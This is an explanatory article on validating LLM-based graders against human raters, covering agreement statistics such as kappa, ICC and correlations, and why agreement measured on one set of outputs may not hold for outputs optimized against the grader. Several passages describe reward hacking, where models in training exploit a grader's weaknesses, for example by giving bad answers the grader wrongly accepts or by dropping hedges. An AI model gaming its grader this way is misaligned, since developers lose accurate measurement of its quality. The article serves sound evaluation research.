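# Validating automated graders for outputs optimized against them

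## Automated graders and the agreement study

An automated grader is a program that scores the output of an AI system. Developers build graders because human rating is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from paid occupations, each comparison took experts more than an hour on average. An automated grader can score thousands of outputs. For open-ended text, the grader is often itself a language model, which many papers call a "judge". *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found such judges in fewer than 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, while 43% of the 2025 papers used human raters.

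Automated graders make mistakes, so a careful developer checks a grader against people before relying on it. In this check, called an agreement study, people and the grader rate the same sample of outputs, and a statistic summarizes how well their ratings match. Developers often reuse the grader afterwards, for example to rank new systems or to supply the signal from which a model learns. A model trained this way produces outputs that nobody rated in the original study, and it produces them because similar outputs scored well. Determining how far the original statistic applies to these outputs is harder than measuring agreement on the original sample.

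### What a grader receives and returns

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes code-based graders from graders that use language models. A code-based grader runs a fixed check, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. These checks are cheap to run and repeatable, but brittle. On one benchmark, the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%.

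A model-based grader can handle answers that no fixed check anticipates. Its prompt contains the user's request, the output to be graded and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. Some prompts also include a reference answer. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) used a six-part rubric to score medical students' summaries of patient cases. Two parts, including factual accuracy, are scored 0 or 1. The other four, including how far the summary narrows down the diagnosis, are scored 0, 1 or 2.

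The grader returns a number, a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs. In one example from OpenAI's *Graders* documentation, the grader is instructed to give 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 for anything else. Microsoft documents a variant that sorts text into categories, some of which count as a pass. The *GDPval* grader compares two pieces of work and picks the better one. Developers can also combine graders by formula, for instance by averaging a strict check on an email address with a lenient one on a name.

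A grader here means the combination of model, prompt, rubric and settings. Changing the prompt alone can change how often the grader is right. All four language models that Stadler and colleagues tested matched the experts most closely when the prompt contained worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. An agreement study is therefore evidence about one combination, and only weak evidence about the model itself.

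### The steps of an agreement study

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a clear example of the procedure. It used a random sample of three items for each of 53 diseases or conditions, 159 in all, with answers from a single system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged whether each answer met each criterion, without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. Their majority verdict became the reference label, the rating that a study treats as correct. The grader judged the same criteria from the same inputs.

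The developers then computed several statistics, including kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The main one was macro-F1, which weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally so that the more common kind doesn't dominate the score. Under their acceptance rule, the grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 included the physicians' mean.

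Each step involves choices, and some of them affect the result considerably. Sampling determines the validation population, which is the set of outputs and systems the study provides evidence about. The clinical benchmark sampled answers from only one system. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, used models from three companies, while Stadler and colleagues used texts written by students. Student writing may be a poor guide to how a grader treats machine output. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as raters on 20 datasets and found that they agreed with people better on human writing than on machine-generated text.

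When raters differ, studies often use the majority vote. The experts who rated the student summaries instead discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, and *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, averaged three ratings per answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

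Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, object to making each rater pick a single answer. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and people and models settle such cases differently when they have to choose. On one toxicity task, the standard method ranked Mistral Small second from last among eight candidate graders. Mistral Small was the best of the eight when measured against ratings that allowed every reasonable answer, and the grader that the standard method ranked first did 30% worse.

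A language model may score the same text differently each time it grades it. Stadler and colleagues ran every model five times under each prompt and measured stability partly with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the rated items. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly stable, with an ICC of at least 0.99, but even under its best prompt it matched the experts on only 71% of ratings. Stability can be measured without human raters, but it is no substitute for agreement with them.

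The final step is to decide whether the agreement is high enough. Some studies use a verbal scale. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its grader and human raters, which is "substantial" on the widely used Landis–Koch scale. Comparing this figure with the agreement among the humans themselves is more informative. *EUDAIMONIA* also reports agreement among humans, as do *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them.

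| Study | What the raters judged | Grader with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Objective checks, such as computed values and required fields | kappa 0.91 | kappa 0.996 (a version for several raters) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response commits a given violation | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | The "claim outcome" of a response | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |
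| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | 66% agreement | 71% agreement |

A kappa of 0.52 can thus mean that a grader does about as well as a second expert, but it does not show that the labels are good. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians applying the same criteria to the same answers agreed 75.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.51, so no grader could closely match both. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the original HealthBench, whose GPT-4.1 grader reaches a macro-F1 of 0.709. Physicians disagree there in about 22.5% of cases, which limits the score any grader could reach.

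Using agreement between people as the benchmark can also make a grader look better than it is. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the grader agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. This is probably because the study compared the grader with an average of three ratings, which partly cancels individual quirks, but compared people with one another in pairs.

### What the studies report

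Li and colleagues collected 134 healthcare studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used a language model as a grader. Ten of the studies they examined reported kappa against human experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. Thirteen reported raw agreement, which ranged from 66% to 96%, and 13 reported correlation with expert scores, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Agreement tended to be highest on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics. GPT-4o reached the top kappa of 0.88 on the quality of medical images, while counselling responses had some of the lowest correlations. One study had 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because most ratings fell into one category and chance alone would have produced much of the agreement.

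Most of these figures are respectable, but the range doesn't show how much agreement varied within studies. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form. When the researchers altered the concepts and changed nothing else, the same grader's kappa fell to 0.24, far below the review's minimum.

Results outside healthcare vary even more. In tests by Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 across datasets with categorical labels, ranging from −0.24 on a safety dataset to 0.84 on an instruction-following dataset. The models tested date from 2024, so the average is a weak guide to what current models can do, but the variation across tasks seems more likely to persist. Yang and colleagues found moderately high correlations between judges and people for overall quality, but median correlations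 near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

Many researchers never compare their grader with human judgments. Of the 679 papers in that survey that used a language model as a judge, 254 (37%) made the comparison. The published coefficients come from this minority, and perhaps disproportionately from researchers who had a good result to show.

### Later uses of the same grader

Teams tend to collect fewer human ratings after an agreement study goes well. In one guide, Anthropic advises that occasional human review is enough once a grader is robust, but also recommends frequent comparison with experts where quality is subjective, as it is for research reports. Meanwhile, teams start using the grader for other purposes.

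The simplest use of an automated grader is to rank systems. A developer gives several systems the same prompts and orders them by average score or by the share of outputs that pass. The agreement study need not have included outputs from any of these systems.

Developers can also use a grader to choose among one system's outputs without changing the system. In best-of-*n*, the system generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

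Filtering training data applies the same idea on a larger scale. A developer generates a pool of outputs, discards those that score below a cut-off and trains a new model on the rest. Any bad output that the grader accepts becomes an example for the new model to imitate.

Developers also use graders to choose between whole models. Training yields many candidates, from different settings or different stages of the same run, and developers may release the one with the best average score. Developers can also merge several models into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A simple merge takes a weighted average of the parameters, and a developer can try many weightings and keep the one that produces the highest-scoring outputs.

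Reinforcement learning ties the model to the grader most closely. The model in training, called the policy, produces outputs, and the grader's score for each output is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the method as exploring possible solutions and reinforcing the strategies that earn more reward. OpenAI built a grader product for this purpose and is now phasing it out. The product's documentation warns that models in training sometimes exploit a grader's weaknesses, getting high scores from the grader and low ones from human experts.

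### Two hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a developer has checked a pass/fail grader on 200 answers from one model. Human raters marked 100 good and 100 bad. The grader's verdicts were as follows.

| Human rating | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good (100 answers) | 90 | 10 |
| Bad (100 answers) | 10 | 90 |

The grader matches the human rating on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%. Kappa is 0.80, slightly above the median in the healthcare review. The grader accepts 10% of the bad answers (its false-positive rate), and 90 of the 100 answers it accepts are good. Most developers would readily use a grader with these results.

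The developer now trains the model using the grader's verdict as the reward. By the end, the grader accepts nearly everything the model writes. The model may have learned to give good answers, or to give bad answers of the kind the grader wrongly accepted ten times in the original check. All 200 human ratings date from before the training, so what can the developer still conclude from them?

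## What kappa, ICC and correlation with human raters measure

The developer in the example measured a kappa of 0.80 in the agreement study, but nobody had rated the answers of the model that came out of training. That kappa depends on both the grader and the 200 answers in the study, half of which happened to be good, so it may not hold for the trained model's answers. Other coefficients depend on the grader and the sample in other ways, and some can be perfect even when the grader never gives the same rating as a human.

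### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is the share of items on which two raters agree. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, uses invented data to show why this can mislead. Observer A answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects. Observers B and C each agree with A 80% of the time, but B answers "no" for 80 subjects and C answers "no" for all 100.

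Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to tell such cases apart. It removes the agreement that two raters would reach if their answers were unrelated:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. A and B each answer "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, so unrelated answers would match in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. They matched in 80%, so their kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A and C also matched in 80% of cases, but chance alone would produce that much agreement, so their kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

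In the running example, the human raters called half the answers good and the grader accepted half. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.90, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

Graders with the same kappa can make quite different errors. The grader in the example accepted 10 bad answers and rejected 10 good ones. If it had instead accepted all 100 good answers and 20 of the bad ones, observed agreement would still be 0.90, chance agreement 0.50 and kappa 0.80, but the false-positive rate would have doubled to 20%. Kappa would also be 0.80 for a grader that accepted no bad answers and rejected 20 good ones. These differences matter to a developer who plans to use the verdicts as a reward, because a model can earn reward from every kind of bad answer that the grader accepts.

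### The share of good answers

Now suppose the grader makes errors at the same rates, but 190 of the 200 answers are good and 10 are bad. The grader accepts 171 of the good answers and one of the bad ones. It still matches the human rating 90% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.43 because both raters now label so many answers good that chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

| Share of answers that are good | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
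|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

In every row, the grader accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and only the answers differ. Bland derives a similar result for two raters who both make mistakes. Unless they are purely guessing, kappa is highest when the two categories are equally common and shrinks as one becomes rare. If both raters are independently right 90% of the time, Bland's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 for a balanced sample and 0.25 when 95% of the answers are good. Mistakes in the human ratings therefore lower the grader's kappa too.

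Bland also points out that if a study includes more examples of a rare category than the population does, its kappa will be higher than the population's. Developers have a good reason to collect extra bad answers, because they need enough of them to estimate the false-positive rate. But the kappa from such a sample doesn't describe ordinary use. Reporting the false-positive and false-negative rates alongside kappa avoids this problem, because changing the mix of good and bad answers doesn't change those rates, provided that each group still contains the same kinds of answers.

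*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges. One of its benchmarks, RewardBench, consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The standard software for loading RewardBench always puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "A" and kappa is 0 for every judge, however often the judge is right. After the researchers randomized the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

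The same arithmetic applies at the end of the running example, where the grader accepts nearly everything the trained model writes. If it accepts every answer, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the share of answers that are good, so kappa is 0 whether that share is 95% or 5%. The developer therefore can't tell from a new kappa whether the trained model's answers are mostly good, and needs to look at the share of accepted answers that human raters call good.

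### Sample size and verbal labels

A kappa from 200 answers is an estimate, and another 200 answers from the same model would give a somewhat different one. Bland gives an approximate standard error for samples that aren't too small, where *n* is the number of items:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / *n*] / (1 − chance agreement)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the running example, it runs from 0.72 to 0.88. With only 64 answers and the same rates of agreement, it would run from 0.65 to 0.95. An unbalanced sample also widens the interval, because the denominator shrinks. With 200 answers of which 95% are good, the interval around an estimate of 0.43 runs from about 0.20 to 0.67.

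The false-positive rate can be even less certain than kappa, because it is estimated from the bad answers alone. In the balanced sample, the grader accepted 10 of 100 bad answers, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. In the unbalanced sample, it accepted 1 of 10, and the interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. A study of 200 answers can therefore seem large enough but contain almost no information about false positives, the error that matters most for training.

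These intervals account only for random variation between samples from the same population, not for a change of population, such as a switch from the original model's answers to those of a model trained on the grader's scores.

Many papers describe kappa values in words. On the Landis–Koch scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The statistician Douglas Altman proposed nearly the same bands in 1991 but called the top two "good" and "very good". Bland prefers Altman's wording because he finds "almost perfect" too good to be true, and he treats both scales as rough guides. The amount of agreement needed depends on the use.

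The running example shows that the labels add little. The same grader with the same error rates is "substantial" on the balanced sample and "moderate" on the unbalanced one, and the interval for the balanced sample extends into "almost perfect". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between its two human raters, which is on the boundary between two labels, and calls it "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another.

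### Partial credit

Ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, which is reasonable for a pass/fail verdict but harsh for a five-point scale. Suppose human raters score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the grader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The grader ranks the answers correctly and gets the gaps between them right, but scores each one point too low. Observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is 0.19, since unrelated scores with these frequencies would sometimes coincide, so kappa is about −0.23.

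Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the coefficient to allow partial credit. Each disagreement receives a penalty, and larger disagreements can receive larger penalties:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Researchers have to choose the penalties. A linear penalty equals the number of points between the two scores, and a quadratic penalty equals the square of that number. In the example, every pair of scores is one point apart, so the average observed penalty is 1 under either rule. The penalty expected by chance is 1.5 with linear weights and 3.5 with quadratic weights, so weighted kappa is 0.33 or 0.71, respectively. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its weighted kappa.

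Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled ratings, whereas kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. Alpha also works with more than two raters and can treat scores as categories, ranks or numbers. That choice matters as much as the choice of weights in weighted kappa. In the example, alpha is 0.71 if the scores are treated as numbers and −0.12 if they are treated as unrelated categories. For two raters and simple categories, alpha and kappa are usually close. Norman and colleagues found that they differed by no more than about 0.03 for any judge tested.

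### Correlation

Correlation coefficients measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Three of them are common in agreement studies.

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's rho applies the same formula to ranks, so that only the order of the scores matters. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of items and compares the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders:

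tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau all run from −1 to 1. All three equal 1 for a grader that always scores one point below the human raters, even though its scores never match theirs. Pearson's *r* would also be 1 if the grader doubled every human score. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are unaffected by any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. If the human scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the grader, on a ten-point scale, gives 1, 2, 3 and 10, both rank correlations are 1 and Pearson's *r* is 0.89. Tied scores require a small adjustment to the rank correlations.

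A rank correlation also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes are. Suppose a grader ranks four answers correctly except that it swaps the best two. Tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.80, the same as if it had swapped the worst two. A developer who keeps only the top answer would get the wrong one if the best two were swapped, but not if the worst two were. A correlation pooled over many prompts may also come mostly from differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt.

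### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation compares variation between items with total variation, so it lies between correlation and exact agreement. The *Wiley Encyclopedia of Clinical Trials* (2008) calls it the usual measure of a rater's consistency with itself when scores are continuous.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, which can give very different results. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six and noted that researchers often failed to report which one they had used. The version depends on whether the same raters score every item, whether it counts as an error when one rater is stricter than another overall, and whether the coefficient describes a single rating or the average of several.

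The formulas use mean squares from an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the scores by source. In the table, *B* is the mean square for variation between items, *J* for variation between raters' average scores, and *E* for the remaining variation. Each of the *k* raters scores all *n* items.

| Version of the ICC | Formula | Data of Shrout and Fleiss | Grader one point too strict |
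|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, single rating | (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*E*) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Absolute agreement, single rating | (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*E* + *k*(*J* − *E*)/*n*) | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Consistency, average rating | (*B* − *E*) / *B* | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Absolute agreement, average rating | (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*J* − *E*)/*n*) | 0.62 | 0.87 |

For the strict grader, *B* is 3.33 and *J* is 2. *E* is 0 because a constant difference of one point leaves no residual variation. Absolute agreement for a single rating is 3.33 / (3.33 + 2 × 2/4), or about 0.77. Consistency is 1 because its formula omits the term for differences between raters.

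The example from Shrout and Fleiss has four raters and six items. The remaining two versions of the ICC, for studies where each item has its own set of raters, give 0.17 for a single rating and 0.44 for an average. The ICC for the same table of scores therefore ranges from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the formula.

John Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency should never count as reliability and that raters are reliable only if they agree. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed. If one rater scores everything and the researcher only wants to correlate those scores with something else, the rater's overall strictness doesn't affect the correlation, so the absolute-agreement ICC understates how useful the scores are.

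Their argument also applies to automated graders. A developer who ranks several systems with one grader can ignore a constant error of one point, because it lowers every system's score equally, but a developer who releases only answers that score 4 or more can't. In the example, human raters would pass two of the four answers and the grader would pass one. The consistency ICC would therefore suit the ranking, and the absolute-agreement ICC would suit the cut-off. A constant error is also easy to correct once someone has found it, since adding a point to every score gives perfect agreement. The consistency ICC does fall when a grader stretches the scale. If human raters give 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the grader gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, the single-rating consistency ICC is 0.80, although Pearson's *r* is still 1.

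The choice between a single rating and an average deserves the same care. Averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors, so the averaged version is higher whenever the single-rating version is positive. If ρ is the ICC of one rating, the mean of *m* ratings has an ICC of

*m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

An ICC of 0.71 for a single rating rises to 0.91 for the average of four raters. A developer who averages four ratings in the study but relies on one rating afterwards should report the lower figure. Averaging repeated runs of one grader reduces only the random variation between runs, so any mistake the grader makes every time remains.

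Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that Cohen's kappa and three similar coefficients are both chance-corrected measures of agreement and intraclass correlations (ICCs), each under a different model of the ratings. So the ICC also depends on the sample. It falls when the items are more alike, even if the raters' errors stay the same size.

### Correlation and agreement compared

High correlation with low agreement suggests a grader that orders outputs well but uses the scale differently from people. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, applied this idea to disagreement between graders by having three models score the same 200 outputs for each of its measures. On a measure of whether answers kept to a topic, alpha was 0.55 and Spearman's rho was 0.57, both below the conventional minimum of 0.67. If the graders had differed only in how they used the scale,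 rho would have been high despite the low alpha. They were putting the outputs in different orders, so rescaling their scores would not make them agree.

In a study by Nvidia researchers, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, correlation was only the first of two tests. The researchers asked 54 language models to compare 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three human experts rated each answer as well. To pass the first test, a model needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models did. For the second, the researchers computed each model's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with one another, which averaged 0.80. They expressed the difference as a *z*-score:

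*z* = (model's kappa − mean human kappa) / (standard deviation of the human kappas)

A model passed if its *z*-score was above −1. Twenty-seven of the 36 models passed, including four that scored above 1, which means they agreed with the experts unusually well. Han and colleagues leave open whether such models are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

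The case for the second test rests on a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Such a judge is possible, but none of the 54 models behaved like this. A stricter correlation test would have passed the same models, because every model with a correlation of at least 0.826 passed both tests and every model at or below 0.823 failed. The *z*-scores are also rather fragile, because three experts give only three kappas for estimating a standard deviation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same kappa, 0.73, but *z*-scores of −1.55 and −2.73.

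### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The June 2026 study by Norman and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of these statistics, covering 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. Besides RewardBench, it used MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with human preferences as the reference labels, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers.

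On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points lower than "exact match", the rate at which a judge picked the answer that people preferred. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had a kappa of 0.51 and an exact match of 84.9%.

Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, although the study attributes the gap to it. A judge on MT-Bench can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or declare a tie. If all three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to bring kappa down to 0.51. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. Exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them, and a judge that always picks a winner disagrees with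 people on every one of those. Because the two statistics seem to cover different comparisons, it helps to check which items a percentage leaves out before attributing the difference to chance.

The judges' order also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but fell 14 or 15 places on JudgeBench (the paper gives both figures), while Minimax M2.7 rose by 11 or 12. One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all fall between 0.38 and 0.51. By Bland's formula, a kappa of 0.45 over 2,391 comparisons has a margin of error of roughly 0.03, while neighbouring judges are less than 0.01 apart on average. Much of the MT-Bench ranking could therefore be noise. On JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, so noise can't explain all of the reordering. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge that predicts which answer people will like may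 still miss an error in a proof.

Norman and colleagues then asked the judges the same questions again. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test–retest reliability (Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs) of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench items. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a reliability of 0.988 and verdicts that changed on 12% of MT-Bench comparisons when the answers were swapped.

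A grader can be repeatable without being accurate. For example, one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Repeatability can even be a drawback in training, because a model can more easily learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### What an overall coefficient hides

A grader often applies several criteria, and a single coefficient for all of them can hide poor agreement on one. Reese and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to people with symptoms of psychosis. They turned case descriptions from the clinical literature into 16 messages written as if by a patient, and collected a response to each from four models. Two human raters judged the 64 responses on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the response fails to suggest professional help and whether it elaborates on the user's delusion. The raters discussed their disagreements, and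 their agreed verdicts became the reference labels.

Three language models judged the same responses. Over all seven criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 (Kimi) to 1.00 (Gemini, on whether the response failed to recommend professional help). The majority vote of the three models had an overall kappa of 0.74 and nearly the same spread, from 0.34 on elaborating on delusions to 0.97 on failing to recommend professional help.

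Reese and colleagues suggest that it is harder to say what counts as elaborating on a delusion. Elaboration is also among the most dangerous things a chatbot could do in this setting. In one response, Llama told a user who reported being pursued by hostile forces to consider a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". Someone who used these graders to choose a safer chatbot because of the overall 0.74 would depend most on their judgments of elaboration, which have the lowest agreement with human raters.

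Some of the spread may have other causes. The researchers chose kappa partly because they expected mostly "no" verdicts and considered it robust to that imbalance. A grader can't get a high kappa by always answering "no", but kappa also falls when violations are rare, so kappas aren't strictly comparable between criteria with different violation rates. Each criterion also had only 64 responses. Even if half were violations, the interval around a kappa of 0.34 would run from about 0.11 to 0.57, and it would be wider if violations were rarer. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

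Checking each criterion separately requires more human ratings. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn more from a small number of ratings. Several other language models first score every output, which costs little, and the researchers measure how well the grader agrees with them on the full set. They then draw 20 random subsets of the size they can afford to have people rate. People rate only the subset in which the grader's agreement with the other models is closest to its full-set value.

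Across 15 datasets and four coefficients (the ICC, Krippendorff's alpha, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau), the method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a random subset. It reached the same accuracy with about a third fewer human ratings. The method works only to the extent that a subset typical for agreement between models is also typical for agreement between the grader and people. Like every coefficient in the table below, the estimate describes the set of outputs from which the subset came.

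| Coefficient | What a high value establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Grader and human raters usually gave the same verdict | Agreement by chance; which kind of error the grader makes |
| Cohen's kappa | They agreed more often than chance would explain | The false-positive rate; how far apart differing scores were. Depends on the share of good outputs |
| Weighted kappa | Large disagreements were rare compared with chance | Whether the disagreements lean one way. Depends on the choice of weights |
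| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters disagreed less than chance would explain | Which rater is at fault. Depends on whether scores count as categories, ranks or numbers |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Differences between outputs were large compared with all rating errors, including overall strictness | The kinds of output on which errors occur. Depends on how varied the outputs are |
| ICC, consistency | Raters separated the outputs in the same way | Constant strictness or leniency |
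| ICC, average of several ratings | The average rating is reliable | The reliability of a single rating |
| Pearson correlation | Scores followed a straight line | Constant strictness; stretching of the scale |
| Spearman and Kendall correlation | Outputs came in a similar order | The size of the gaps between scores; whether the errors are at the top of the ranking |
| Test–retest reliability | The grader gave similar scores when it repeated the task | Whether the scores were right |

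## Why agreement on one set of outputs may fail on another

A grader may agree with human raters on one set of outputs because it responds to the same qualities they do, or because it responds to something that merely accompanied those qualities in the sample, such as length. Kappa can be the same in both cases, but whether the grader will do as well on other outputs depends on which reason applies.

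### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its users want to know. The repeatable but biased judges that Norman and colleagues found were reliable but not valid.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models for both properties in August 2026. Each model judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some of the researchers' edits changed only a claim's formatting, register or word order, so a valid judge should keep its verdict. Other edits made the claim go too far, either by widening its scope (from one river basin to all of them, say) or by stating it more firmly, for instance by deleting a hedge. Three annotators labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited claims without knowing which sentence was the edit. The researchers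 kept 246 edits that a majority agreed had changed the claim as intended and 96 that a majority agreed had left its meaning unchanged.

The researchers set a cut-off for each judge's scores so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have made a difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9.3%. The judges caught 38.3% of widened claims, 26.2% of claims made firmer, and only 21.0% of deleted hedges. A model trained against such a judge could therefore drop its hedges and lose little reward.

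All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger graders may well do better. Some of the misses may also come from coarse verdicts, since a score can change without crossing the cut-off. The paper's abstract reports how prompts for accuracy affect widened and firmer claims, but its results section lists that test as not run.

Ordinary agreement studies could easily miss this weakness, because people's labels are partly predictable from surface features. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that saw only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It picked the preferred answer in 55% of pairs from RM-Bench, 62% from RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67% from MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. (The abstract gives this range for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no comparable figure.) RewardBench's developers tried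 to remove long answers' advantage by making the better answer no longer than the worse one. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

Surface features can't explain all of the agreement on these sets. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested matched people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, far more than the surface-only predictor's 67%. But 67% is a fairer baseline than 50%, and on some sets the baseline is much higher. On one set, where the labels recorded how the developers had generated each answer, the surface-only predictor was right 99.6% of the time, so even near-perfect agreement with those labels would be almost no evidence that a judge is valid.

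### Items with more than one defensible rating

The human ratings can also hide differences between the grader and people when raters have to pick one of several reasonable labels. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic. Those raters may be sure that it is toxic while the rest are sure that it isn't, or all the raters may consider both answers reasonable and 40% happen to pick "toxic". The recorded ratings are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice ratings reveal which labels raters found reasonable only if the task specifies how to handle such items, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

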